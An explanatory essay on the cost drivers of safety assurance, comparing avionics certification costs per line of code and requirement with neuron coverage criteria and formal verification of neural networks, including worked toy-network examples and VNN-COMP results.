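# What drives the cost of assuring a neural network: parameters, behaviours or deployment scope

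## Assurance and its cost drivers in certified software

Assurance is the work of producing and reviewing evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Makers of aircraft, trains and medical devices have assured their software for decades and can roughly predict the cost, mostly from the number of lines of code or written requirements. These methods work badly for neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour (what it does on a class of inputs or a task, as seen from outside) depends on its parameters, the numbers set by training. It has little code, and nobody writes line-by-line requirements for it. Estimating the cost of assuring one therefore requires a different cost driver, meaning a countable quantity with which the effort of assurance rises. Candidates include the size of the network, the range of inputs and tasks, the hazards and tolerable failure rates,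 the operating conditions, and the training data. This section starts with conventional software because its cost drivers are supported by at least some cost data.

A safety engineer begins with hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a self-driving car following too close to the vehicle ahead or an airliner's control surface moving without a command. A hazard can exist without causing an accident, as when a car tailgates for an hour and hits nothing. Whether a state is hazardous also depends on the surroundings, so engineers write down an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which they intend the system to work. For a shuttle bus, that might be six named streets, in daylight, below 30 km/h, with no snow. Test results from inside the ODD are weak evidence of how the system will behave outside it.

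A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Its top claim, for example that a particular shuttle is acceptably safe on particular streets, is supported by smaller claims, often one per hazard. Those are supported in turn by tests, analyses and operating records. Reviewers look for unsupported claims.

### How developers certify aircraft software

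For software on civil aircraft, the standard DO-178C provides much of the argument ready-made. The American non-profit RTCA publishes the standard, which is known in Europe as ED-12C. EASA, the European regulator, gives guidance on using it in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

The process starts with a system safety assessment, which sets the assurance level of each piece of software according to how its failure would affect the aircraft. Uchenick's *Coverity*, a white paper from the tool vendor Synopsys, lists the levels: A if the failure would be catastrophic, B if hazardous, C if major, D if minor, and E if it would have no effect on the aircraft's operation or the pilot's workload.

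The developers then write requirements precise enough that a test can show when the code violates them. They refine the high-level requirements into low-level ones, write code from those, and record which requirement each piece of code implements. They use these records to find requirements that still need code, and code that must be removed or justified because it implements no requirement. Testers write their tests from the requirements, run them, and only then measure structural coverage, the share of the program's internal elements that the tests exercise. If the tests never execute a branch, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the branch should not be there.

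The software level determines how thorough the testing must be. For example, a line of code might sound a warning if the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. At level C, the tests must execute every statement, which takes one test with the aircraft low and the gear up. Level B also requires testing both outcomes of the decision, so the testers add a case in which the warning does not sound. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests: low with gear up, low with gear down, and high with gear up. The number of tests rises with the level even though the code stays the same. For some objectives, someone other than the developer must do the checking, and the number of those objectives also grows with the level.

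### A simple cost model

One formula is enough to compare candidate drivers:

cost per release = fixed cost + (quantity counted × unit rate × rigour multiplier)

The fixed cost covers the plans, tools, process documents and dealings with the authority that a project needs whatever its size. Solcept's *What is the Development Effort?*, a consultancy web page, warns that its rates are too low for very small projects because documentation takes up a larger share of the work, which is what a fixed cost would produce. The quantity measures whichever driver the estimator has chosen, the unit rate is the cost of one unit at a baseline level of scrutiny, and the rigour multiplier raises that rate for more critical software. The formula applies to each release because changes require earlier evidence to be re-examined. In Avionics' *DO-178C*, a trade magazine article, RTCA's programme director, Rebecca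 Morrison, names re-testing as one of the biggest costs and says that developers can limit it by showing that a change to one part does not affect the others.

A good cost driver must be countable early, before most of the money is spent. It must also predict effort, so that a project with twice the count costs about twice as much. And it should be hard to game, since a supplier whose budget depends on the count has an incentive to manipulate it.

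### What a line of code costs

Uchenick puts the typical cost of DO-178 certification at $25 to $100 per line of code. Assuming that rate includes fixed costs, certifying 100,000 lines costs $2.5 million to $10 million. He adds that auditors' scrutiny of the most critical code can double the cost, so a rigour multiplier of 2 gives $5 million to $20 million. The highest of these estimates is eight times the lowest.

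These numbers are weak evidence. Uchenick was a sales engineer, his paper promotes a tool for lowering this cost, and he gives no data for the range. The figure in Avionics, on the order of $100 per line in some cases, comes from another vendor.

Productivity rates are somewhat better. Koopman (2018), in *Cost of highly safety critical software*, reproduced a set from a report on flight-critical radio communications hosted on the website of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. The last two columns below apply those rates to 100,000 lines, at $50 an hour and eight hours a day. The hourly rate is the one Solcept uses for its own conversions. It is probably low for senior engineers, and at $100 an hour every cost doubles.

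| Level | Lines per day | Person-days for 100,000 lines | Cost at $400 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3–12 | 8,300–33,300 | $3.3M–$13.3M |
| B | 8–20 | 5,000–12,500 | $2.0M–$5.0M |
| C | 15–40 | 2,500–6,700 | $1.0M–$2.7M |
| D | 25–64 | 1,600–4,000 | $0.6M–$1.6M |

The lines-per-day figures presumably cover all the work of producing the software, while Uchenick's figures are for certification, so the two sets overlap but measure different things. The report also predates DO-178C. Solcept traces the report to the avionics maker Rockwell Collins and notes that it cites "industry averages" of unknown source. Solcept bases its own rates partly on Koopman's post and also cites Uchenick's paper, so agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it looks.

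Estimates of the rigour multiplier also disagree. For the step from level D to level B, Solcept finds a factor of 1.5 in one consultant's publications and 2.2 in the Rockwell Collins report, while the lines-per-day ranges in that same report imply about 3. For the step from B to A, the table suggests a factor of roughly 1.7 to 2.7, but AFuzion, a consultancy, calls it a myth that this step brings the biggest jump in software cost. It argues that the hundredfold gain in reliability at level A has to come from redundant hardware.

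### One project with real hours

Estimators commonly use COCOMO II (the Constructive Cost Model), which raises the number of lines of code to a power and then applies multipliers for factors such as required reliability, complexity and team skill. They seldom multiply lines by a flat rate. *Applying COCOMO II for a DO-178C Safety-Critical Software Effort Estimation* (2019) is a case study of the method on a level A project, the fly-by-wire flight control software of an anonymised aircraft programme.

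At the planning stage the team guessed 140,000 lines. Their ratings gave an exponent of 1.11 and a combined multiplier of 1.767, and the formula then read:

effort = 2.94 × 140^1.11 × 1.767 ≈ 1,257 person-months

The exponent means that doubling the code multiplies the effort by about 2.16, so the straight-line cost model above is a slight simplification. The project actually took 1,780 person-months and produced about 170,000 lines of code. It ran for 54 months, against an estimate of 30.6.

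The study reports a relative error of 40%, but by its own definition, which divides the shortfall by the actual effort, the error is 29% (523 of 1,780 person-months). The 40% presumably came from dividing by the estimate, which gives 42%. More than half of the shortfall is due to the line count, which was estimated before anyone knew how many lines there would be. With 170,000 lines in the same equation, the estimate rises to about 1,560 person-months, 12% below the actual effort. The study attributes the shortfall to COCOMO II making no allowance for the reviews, coverage analysis and independent checking that DO-178C requires, and this may well account for the rest. At level A, 43 of the 71 objectives concern verification, and staffing peaked in that phase.

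The hours are more useful than the error rate because they were recorded. The total was 270,560 hours for 170,000 lines, or 1.6 hours per line. That is five lines in an eight-hour day, which is within Koopman's range for level A. At $50 an hour, each line costs $80, and 100,000 lines cost $8 million. These figures come from one project, and the hours include development as well as assurance.

### Counting requirements instead

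The size of a certification project can be measured in requirements as well as lines of code. Uchenick describes a recent certification with about 1,300 requirements and says that a project typically needs one test procedure for every two to four. At that rate, someone must write, review and run 325 to 650 procedures. For DO-254, the sister standard for airborne hardware, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Estimating the effort and cost of a DO-254 program* suggests measuring complexity by requirements for a new design and by lines of code for an existing design that engineers are reworking to comply.

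The most developed scheme of this kind is COSYSMO, the Constructive Systems Engineering Cost Model, which estimates the engineering effort on a whole system and so takes in more than its software. Valerdi and Raj (2005), in *Sea Level Requirements as Systems Engineering Size Metrics*, explain that its working group, drawn from aerospace firms, government and academia, settled on four things to count: requirements, interfaces, critical algorithms and operational scenarios. Most of the experts thought that the number of requirements indicated the size of the job but could not predict effort alone. Users weight each item as easy, nominal or difficult and add everything up into a number of equivalent requirements. The toolmaker Softstar Systems gives the resulting equation as

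hours = 38.55 × effort multiplier × size^1.06

so 100 equivalent requirements at a multiplier of 1 take about 5,080 hours, or 51 hours each.

Requirements have the great advantage of existing before code, but people disagree on what counts as one. In Valerdi and Raj's example, a prime contractor turns a customer's objectives into 10 requirements, a subcontractor expands these to 100, and the next subcontractor expands them to 1,000, all for the same system. A supplier who wanted a larger budget could count one level further down. Valerdi and Raj propose a set of counting rules to prevent this. Their main rule is to count requirements at the level at which engineers design and test the system of interest.

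The evidence for the rules on counting requirements comes from two sets of projects. The number of requirements explained 2% of the variation in effort (an R² of 0.02) across 14 student software projects without the rules, and 55% across 35 projects at six aerospace companies with them. This comparison overstates the benefit of the rules. The groups also differed in experience, in the kind of work and in how much anyone cared about the requirements, and the students' effort was estimated from lines of code using COCOMO II, not recorded in hours. But the 55% doesn't depend on the comparison, and it is decent evidence that requirements predict effort when everyone counts them the same way, although nearly half of the variation has other causes.

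Later work dealt with second versions of a system. Valerdi, Gaffney and colleagues, in *Extensions of COSYSMO to Represent Reuse*, convert new, modified, reused and deleted requirements into one total, weighting each by its cost relative to a new one:

equivalent new = new + (c_M × modified) + (c_R × reused) + (c_D × deleted)

They expect the weight for reused requirements to be at most 1, but allow it to exceed 1 for modified and deleted requirements, since a team may have to undo finished work.

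### Proof effort and the size of the claim

In the most rigorous projects, engineers replace some of the testing with mathematical proof. The best-known case is seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code matches its specification. According to a secondhand summary in *AI could make formal verification economically viable at scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,700 lines of C. That is roughly four hours of work per line of code, compared with 1.6 in the fly-by-wire project.

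Treating four hours as the unit rate for proof would be a mistake, as the blogger microkerneldude (2025) explains in *Benchmarking crimes meet formal verification*. A ratio is only useful if the two quantities rise together linearly, and proof size does not rise linearly with the size of what is being proved. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, compared the length of formal statements with the length of their proofs and found a consistent quadratic relationship. *Proof Measurement and Estimation*, a project page from the seL4 group Trustworthy Systems, gives the sample as 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and a public archive of proofs. *Productivity for proof engineering*, a companion study of nine seL4-related projects, found that effort in person-weeks rises linearly with lines of proof. Together, these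 findings imply that a statement twice as long needs about four times the work.

The cost here depends on the claim being proved, and the history of seL4 gives a second example. According to *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016), the team first proved that a version of the kernel in the programming language Haskell met the specification, and then that the C code matched the Haskell. Stopping after the first step would have saved about a third of the proof effort, but with a weaker guarantee for the same kernel. These findings are not yet enough to predict what a given claim will cost. Klein (2017), summarising the group's measurements, says only that they indicate an estimation model might exist.

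### Where a trained model breaks the scheme

The program that runs a neural network passes an input through a series of layers, multiplying by parameters and adding up. Much the same few thousand lines can serve a network with a million parameters or a billion. If there are 5,000 lines, at $100 each with a rigour multiplier of 2, assurance would cost $1 million for either network, whether it reads postcodes or detects runways. The line count is easy to get early and reasonably hard to game, but it no longer reflects how much work assurance takes.

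Requirements tracing also fails for neural networks. A reviewer can ask which requirement a line of avionics code implements, but training adjusts a network's parameters together to reduce the error on a body of examples. No engineer chose any one parameter to satisfy a requirement, and a single parameter usually affects many outputs. A rule that removed everything that couldn't be traced to a requirement would therefore remove the whole network. Structural coverage is also nearly meaningless, because the code has few branches and one input is enough to execute almost all of it. Researchers have responded with neuron coverage, which counts elements inside the network, while aviation guidance for machine learning focuses on the training data. In principle, one could also charge for assurance by the parameter.

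Requirements are a slightly better guide than code to the cost of assuring a neural network. A tester can check a high-level requirement such as "Detect the runway from three nautical miles in clear weather". But developers can't break it into more detailed requirements, because nobody can write out which arrangements of pixels make a runway. That is usually why they trained a network. With one test procedure for every two to four requirements, the whole function would get a single test.

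## Neuron coverage as a counterpart to code coverage

Testers can't determine from a requirement like "Detect the runway" when to stop testing. For conventional code, structural coverage helps, because a line that was never executed may contain a fault the tests could not have found. Neuron coverage applies the same reasoning to networks. A neuron is a unit that adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a result. If a neuron stays off in every test, testers haven't seen how switching it on affects the network's output.

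Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017 with the testing tool DeepXplore. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, describe it as the counterpart of statement coverage. They think structural criteria are more likely than others to enter certification procedures because such criteria resemble established ones. Sekhon (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, argues that tests should exercise every part of a network's decision logic at least once, as with code. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, expect coverage measurements to serve as evidence in safety cases.

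None of these papers proposes a cost model, but their method implies one. If coverage worked for networks as it does for code, the number of elements to cover would measure the amount of work, so a bigger network would cost more to assure.

### The criteria on a four-neuron network

A toy network can show how the criteria work. Its two inputs, x and y, feed neurons A and B, which feed C and D. Each neuron follows the common ReLU rule, outputting its sum if the sum is positive and zero (it is "off") otherwise.

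- A = x − y
- B = x + y − 4
- C = A − B − 1
- D = A + B − 2

Four tests give these outputs:

| Test | x, y | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 0 | 3 | off | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 6 | off | 4 | off | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | off | off | off | off |
| 4 | 5, 2 | 3 | 3 | off | 4 |

DeepXplore's neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test switches on. Test 1 switches on neurons A, C and D, and test 2 adds B, so these two tests reach 100%. Testers can set a threshold above zero to exclude weak outputs. With a threshold of 2.5, coverage for all four tests is 75%, because C's output never gets above 2.

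In 2018 Ma and colleagues published DeepGauge, a set of finer criteria. For k-multisection coverage, the tester runs the training data through the network, notes each neuron's lowest and highest output, and divides the range between them into k equal sections. Coverage is the share of sections that the tests reach. If every neuron ranged from 0 to 4 in training and k is 4, the four neurons have 16 sections in total. The four tests reach 10 of them, or 62.5%, counting a value on a border as part of the higher section.

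Boundary coverage measures whether tests push neuron outputs outside the training range, with one target above it and one below it for each neuron. The four tests reach none of these targets. A fifth test with x = 6 and y = 1 gives A = 5 and D = 6, which reaches 2 of the 8 targets. No test can reach the four lower targets, because a ReLU neuron never outputs less than zero.

Sun and colleagues adapted modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the level A criterion from avionics. In code, MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change a decision's outcome by itself. In a network, the conditions are the neurons of one layer and the decision is a neuron in the next. For neurons A and B in one layer and C in the next, two tests cover the pair (A, C) if A and C each switch between on and off from one test to the other while B doesn't.

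The toy network has four such pairs. Tests 1 and 2 give full neuron coverage but cover none of the pairs, because A and B both switch between them. Comparing test 3 with test 1 covers (A, C) and (A, D), and comparing it with test 2 covers (B, D). Comparing test 4 with test 1 covers the last pair, (B, C). Sun and colleagues also define three variants that accept a large change in a neuron's value in place of a switch.

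### How fast the count grows

One of the networks that Sun and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits has 378 neurons in its five hidden layers (those between input and output), which contain 76, 55, 74, 98 and 75 neurons. These form 22,852 pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers and about 2.27 billion chains that pass through one neuron in each layer (the product of the five layer sizes). Each chain has 2^5 = 32 possible on/off states, so a criterion that required all of them would have about 73 billion targets. Doubling the width of every hidden layer would double the number of neurons, quadruple the pairs and multiply the chains by 32.

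In a fully connected network, every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, and each connection has one parameter. Measuring the cost of assurance by the number of connected neuron pairs is therefore almost the same as measuring it by the number of parameters.

To generate a test for a pair, Sun and colleagues solved an optimisation problem that took between half a second and a second on a laptop. At one solution per pair, the 22,852 pairs would take only about four and a half hours. Seven billion pairs at a second each would take about 220 years of computing, and the problems take longer to solve in deeper networks. Sun and colleagues also tried testing only the ten strongest connections into each neuron, which gave similar coverage and a similar share of failures. This would leave 3,020 pairs in the network above, and the total would then grow with the number of neurons.

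Sekhon's own criterion uses triplets of neurons, two from one layer and one from the next. LeNet-5, a small network that reads digits, has 651,720 of these triplets. In *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues studied language models with up to seven billion parameters. They ruled out the criteria whose computation grows exponentially and used only those that need the least computation to guide test generation.

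### Full coverage from a handful of tests

A cost driver has to predict effort, and the number of neurons poorly predicts how many tests are needed to cover them. Usman and colleagues explain that every test exercises almost every neuron, which isn't true of the code in a conventional program. Sekhon credits Sun and colleagues with showing that 25 random inputs bring neuron coverage close to 100%. In Sekhon's own experiments, two inputs were enough for LeNet-1, a small digit-recognition network, and further testing still found many failures. However, ten random inputs covered only 30.5% of neurons on average across three LeNet networks.

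The stricter criteria are harder to satisfy, but their results depend heavily on the settings. Usman and colleagues measured the coverage that standard test sets achieved on several networks. The table gives their results for LeNet-1, ResNet20 (which classifies small colour photographs) and TinyTaxiNet (which estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway centre line).

| Criterion | LeNet-1 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
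|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% | 100% | 67.7% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 23.8% | 14.0% | 52.9% |
| Multisection, 10 sections | 95.0% | 98.8% | 62.4% |
| Multisection, 1,000 sections | 60.2% | 71.2% | 43.5% |
| Boundary | 0.9% | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| MC/DC, on/off switches | 5.8% | 24.7% | 27.6% |

The same 10,000 images cover all of LeNet-1 or less than 1% of it, depending on the criterion. A requirement such as "Read the digit" does not specify which threshold or how many sections to use, so a supplier could choose whichever values suited its budget. In language models, even the number of neurons depends on how a neuron is defined. Ren and colleagues counted the outputs of the attention and feed-forward modules, left out several intermediate values, and averaged over all the words in a text.

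In 2023, Yuan and colleagues tried to remove these settings with a criterion called Neural Coverage (NLC), which measures how widely neuron outputs spread over a test set and how the neurons in a layer vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. For example, if two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so adding tests reduces coverage.

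Yuan and colleagues addressed this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. The same four tests score 100 if the ±10 pair comes first and 62.5 if the ±5 pair does. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and found that the lowest score was as much as 10.42% below the highest. The last layer also contributed over 89% of the total, so the score reflects little of the rest of the network. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot tell from the score when testing is complete.

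### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Harel-Canada and colleagues asked in 2020 whether neuron coverage was a meaningful measure for testing. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, Harel-Canada's team found that increasing coverage could be counterproductive, because the resulting test inputs could be less natural and higher coverage could be associated with finding fewer faults.

Ren and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the effect of errors from the effect of new inputs. They took 5,000 texts that a language model classified correctly and made two altered versions of the set. The alterations in one version left the model's answers unchanged (noise), while those in the other made the answers wrong (adversarial examples). In the paper's illustration, changing "How" to "Htow" does not affect the answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" does.

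Adding the adversarial texts raised coverage only slightly more than adding the noisy ones. The difference should have been much larger if coverage were good at revealing errors. In one family of models, which includes Google's BERT, boundary coverage rose by 19.3 percentage points with noise and by 19.8 with adversarial texts. The average difference over 33 combinations of criterion and model type was 0.32 points according to the abstract, 0.28 according to the detailed results, and about 0.23 when calculated from the printed table. Repeated sampling suggests that many of the differences are real, so coverage does respond to errors, but very weakly.

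Coverage was more useful for generating tests. Ren and colleagues randomly altered texts to produce 10,000 new inputs, of which 1,589 were adversarial. They then repeated this, using the altered texts that increased coverage as starting points for further alterations. With three coverage criteria combined, this produced 2,045 adversarial inputs, a gain of 4.56 percentage points, or 29%. (The paper's introduction gives 3.35%, which doesn't match any of its tables.) Neuron coverage alone produced 1,604, only 15 more than random alteration.

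A 29% gain would be useful, but the comparison used equal numbers of inputs rather than equal computing time. The guided run took about 265 seconds, and the paper gives no time for the random one. With equal time, random alteration might have closed some of the gap.

### Why the analogy fails

When no test executes a line of code, the developer can find out why by tracing it to the requirement it implements. Developers can't do this for a neuron that never switches on, because nobody designed it for a specific function. About a third of TinyTaxiNet's neurons stayed off for all 7,386 test images. Usman and colleagues suggest removing neurons that no test covers, much as developers remove dead code. This might be harmless, or some of those neurons might matter in weather that the test images don't include. The coverage report can't show which is true.

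Failing tests also help less in locating faults in a network. In ordinary code, a failure usually narrows the search to the lines that the test executed, but a test of a network exercises almost every neuron, so a failure barely narrows the search.

The more serious problem is that a network can be right for one input and wrong for a nearby one while using the same neurons. Suppose the toy network answers "runway" when C is greater than D and "no runway" otherwise. Here are two inputs that both come from pictures of a runway:

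| x, y | A | B | C | D | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6, 0.6 | 3 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | runway |
| 3.9, 0.9 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 | no runway |

The second answer is wrong, but all four neurons are on in both cases. The first input alone gives 100% neuron coverage, so a tester who stopped there would miss the fault. Each neuron's output stays within the same quarter of its range, so the second input doesn't increase four-section coverage either. The pair adds nothing to MC/DC because no neuron switches on or off.

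Finer sections would separate these two inputs but add more targets. A still stronger criterion, safety coverage, requires one test for every on/off pattern the network can produce. Sun and colleagues consider this computationally intractable, and it would still treat these two inputs as equivalent, even though the boundary between right and wrong answers runs through the region they share.

### Coverage as a measure of diversity

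Defenders of coverage can reply that its purpose is to show what a set of tests has left out. Kim and colleagues reject NLC but agree that coverage differs from fault-finding. A test set of only adversarial examples could find many faults and still leave most ordinary cases untested. Kim and colleagues also say that researchers have judged coverage almost entirely on adversarial examples and rarely on other faults, such as ordinary inputs that a network gets wrong. The poor results above may therefore understate the value of coverage.

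Ren and colleagues provide the best evidence for this defence. They compared 5,000 varied texts with two artificial sets, one the same size and one larger, made by slightly changing a few of those texts. The varied set should have the highest coverage, followed by the larger artificial set and then the smaller. Coverage followed this order in 26 of 33 configurations on classification tasks and 18 of 22 on translation and summarisation. They also compared 5,000 texts from two categories with 5,000 from one category and 2,500 from that same category. Coverage followed the expected order in 30 of 33 configurations. A random order would be right about one time in six, so coverage clearly responds to something about the variety of the tests.

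The first result is less secure than the second because Kim and colleagues dispute the expected ranking, which Ren and colleagues took from Yuan and colleagues' work on NLC. Kim and colleagues found that adding noise to 100 randomly chosen images could produce a set that retained much of the full test set's diversity, as measured by neuron activations. This objection doesn't apply to the category experiment, because it uses only real texts.

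But if coverage is valuable because it tracks diversity, we should measure the variety of the inputs directly. In the category experiment, anyone with the labels could have counted the categories without looking inside the model. Aviation guidance on training data and carmakers' lists of operating conditions also rely on counting things outside the network. Coverage could still help where there are no labels yet, and Ren and colleagues suggest using it to choose which texts to pay people to label.

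A larger network also doesn't seem to need a more varied test set just because it is larger. Ren and colleagues used test sets of the same size for BERT, which has 110 million parameters, and a LLaMA model with seven billion. Coverage correctly ranked the sets by diversity in 8 of 11 configurations for BERT and 9 of 11 for LLaMA. Measuring coverage takes more computing time on the larger model, but the number of texts to collect and label stays the same.

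## How the cost of formal proof depends on the network and the property

A proof would have caught the fault that the coverage criteria missed. The toy network from the previous section (A = x − y, B = x + y − 4, C = A − B − 1, D = A + B − 2) outputs "runway" when C is greater than D. When all four neurons are on, C − D = 9 − 2x − 2y, so the output changes at x + y = 4.5. This one line of algebra determines the output for every input with that on/off pattern.

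In any ReLU network, once we know which neurons are on, the output is a linear formula in the inputs, and a computer can easily find its lowest value over a region. Verification tools rely on this. The user supplies a property, a precise statement of which outputs are allowed for a given set of inputs, and the tool proves it, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

### Why size should drive the cost

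Formal proof is difficult because of the number of on/off patterns the ReLUs can form. A ReLU is undecided over a region of inputs if it is on for some of them and off for others. With n undecided ReLUs, there can be up to 2^n patterns to check, which is 1,024 for ten ReLUs and about 2 × 10^90 for 300.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate even a simple property is NP-complete, so the difficulty isn't just a weakness of one method. A proposed violation is quick to check, but no known method finds violations quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

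This is because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Each input stands for a statement that is true (1) or false (0), and the designer chooses the parameters so that the output reaches 1 only if the inputs satisfy every clause of the puzzle. A tool that could quickly verify any network could also quickly solve any such puzzle, including those that no known method solves quickly.

This result is the best theoretical case for size as a cost driver. Katz and colleagues don't state it in terms of cost, but it implies that, in the worst case, ten more undecided ReLUs make a proof take about a thousand times as much computation. No other candidate driver is supported by a mathematical result of this kind. However, a budget depends on typical cases, which this result doesn't describe.

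### Branch and bound on the toy network

Most tools avoid checking all the patterns by using branch and bound. Suppose the property is that the toy network answers "runway" for every x from 3 to 3.5 and every y from 0 to 0.9. The tool starts with bound propagation, pushing these ranges through the network one layer at a time:

- A is between 2.1 and 3.5, so it is always on.
- x + y − 4 is between −1 and 0.4, so B is undecided and outputs between 0 and 0.4.
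- C is between 0.7 and 2.5, so it is always on.
- D is between 0.1 and 1.9, so it is always on.

Four neurons could have had 16 patterns, but only two are left. The ranges of C and D overlap, so the bounds don't yet prove that C is greater. The tool therefore branches on B:

- If B is off, C − D = (A − 1) − (A − 2) = 1.
- If B is on, C − D = 9 − 2x − 2y, which is lowest at x = 3.5 and y = 0.9, where it equals 0.2.

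Both results are positive, so the property holds. If either case had remained unresolved, the tool would have branched again, either on another undecided neuron or by halving the input range.

Better bounds can make branching unnecessary. The ranges above treat C and D as if A could be low in one and high in the other at the same time. Linear bound propagation carries formulas forward as well as ranges, so A cancels out and leaves C − D = 1 − 2B. Since B is at most 0.4, the difference is at least 0.2, so one pass completes the proof.

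For the same network, the input region matters just as much. If x may go up to 4, the tool finds a counterexample at x = 4 and y = 0.9, where C is 1.2 and D is 2. If both inputs may range from 0 to 4, all four neurons are undecided and the tool has up to 16 patterns to consider.

### Proof times for networks of the same size

Katz and colleagues tested their method on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the manoeuvres in a lookup table of more than 2 GB and wanted to replace it with 45 networks totalling less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

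Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a bad advisory between the tested points. A proof can rule out bad advisories across a whole range of situations. For example, Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in a stated range with an intruder directly ahead.

The two properties of this kind took an average of 5 and 11 minutes per network to prove. A property about distant, slower intruders took an average of 2.7 hours on 41 networks, and the proof attempts timed out on the other four. One property of a single network took 50 hours, about 600 times the shortest average. Another, that the network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, was still unproved when time ran out.

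All 45 networks are the same size, so size explains none of this variation. Their parameters differ, which may account for some of it, but proof time broadly rose with the number of splits. The 5-minute proofs needed about 570 splits each and the 50-hour proof nearly 550,000, still far fewer than 2^300. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the tightened bounds determined the rest.

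They also ran the commercial solver Gurobi on eight simple properties. It finished three in a second each but did not finish any of the other five within four hours. According to its logs, it was quick whenever it could avoid splitting.

Proofs have become much faster since 2017. In a 2025 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, including the one that had taken 50 hours and the one that Reluplex never finished. The 50-hour proof became at least 1,500 times faster, though some of the speed-up comes from better hardware.

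### Large and small networks in VNN-COMP 2025

That competition was VNN-COMP, which compares verification tools every year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 25 sets of problems, run on cloud machines of equal cost. For each set, it lists the number of parameters and the effective input dimension, which is how many inputs may vary in the property being proved. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes the next edition.

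The table gives results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound.

| Networks | Parameters | Effective input dimension | Track | Proved | Refuted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice networks | 17,000–67M | 2 | regular | 15 | 17 | 32 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | regular | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 500,000–68M | 5 | regular | 9 | 12 | 21 |
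| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5M–3.8M | 3,072 | regular | 100 | 29 | 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6M | 9,408 | regular | 137 | 38 | 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | extended | 125 | 0 | 200 |
| VGG-16 | 138M | up to 150,528 | extended | 17 | 1 | 18 |

α,β-CROWN settled every problem for lattice networks with up to 67 million parameters, but left 75 of 200 open for vision transformers about a thousandth of that size. If parameters determined the cost, the results should have been the other way round. The number of inputs seems to explain them much better, since two vary in one case and 3,072 in the other.

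However, the comparison is unfair to the transformers. Their proposers removed any problem that an attack could refute or a simple bounding method could easily prove, so the 62.5% covers only the harder ones. They also cut the number of layers and attention heads because vision transformers are so difficult to verify. A full-sized one would presumably have done worse, which is some evidence that size raises the cost of proof.

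The lattice networks, however, are easier to verify than their parameter counts suggest, because they have a special structure and converting them to a standard format filled them with zeros. The problems appear, from their running times, to be listed from the smallest network to the largest. The last seven were all refuted, which takes only one bad input, whereas a proof must account for every input in the region. Proof times also rose along the list. Excluding start-up time, α,β-CROWN took about five times as long for the last proof as for the first, and CORA, a slower tool, took about twenty times as long. So even with two inputs, proof time increases with network size, but much more slowly than the number of parameters.

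VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN settled all 18 of its problems. Some of these problems allow only one pixel to change and others allow all 150,528 input values to vary, so the 18 results cover very different claims.

The tracks don't indicate difficulty either. A set entered the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it, and the extended track includes a network with only 275 parameters.

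The CIFAR-100 classifiers make a fairer comparison with the transformers. Both sets of problems have 3,072 varying inputs and a 100-second limit, and both were filtered to remove easy proofs. The classifiers have at least 33 times as many parameters, yet α,β-CROWN settled 64.5% of their problems, a slightly higher share than for the transformers. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, so the comparison may hide some effect of size.

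The number of inputs doesn't fully determine the difficulty of a proof either. α,β-CROWN settled 87.5% of the TinyImageNet problems, which have three times as many inputs as the CIFAR-100 problems and use a network of similar size. It also settled 99 of the 100 problems in the MetaRoom set, where 5,376 input values may vary, but only as far as they would if a camera moved by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turned by a tiny angle. The difficulty depends on how far each input may vary as well as how many do.

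### Counting undecided neurons

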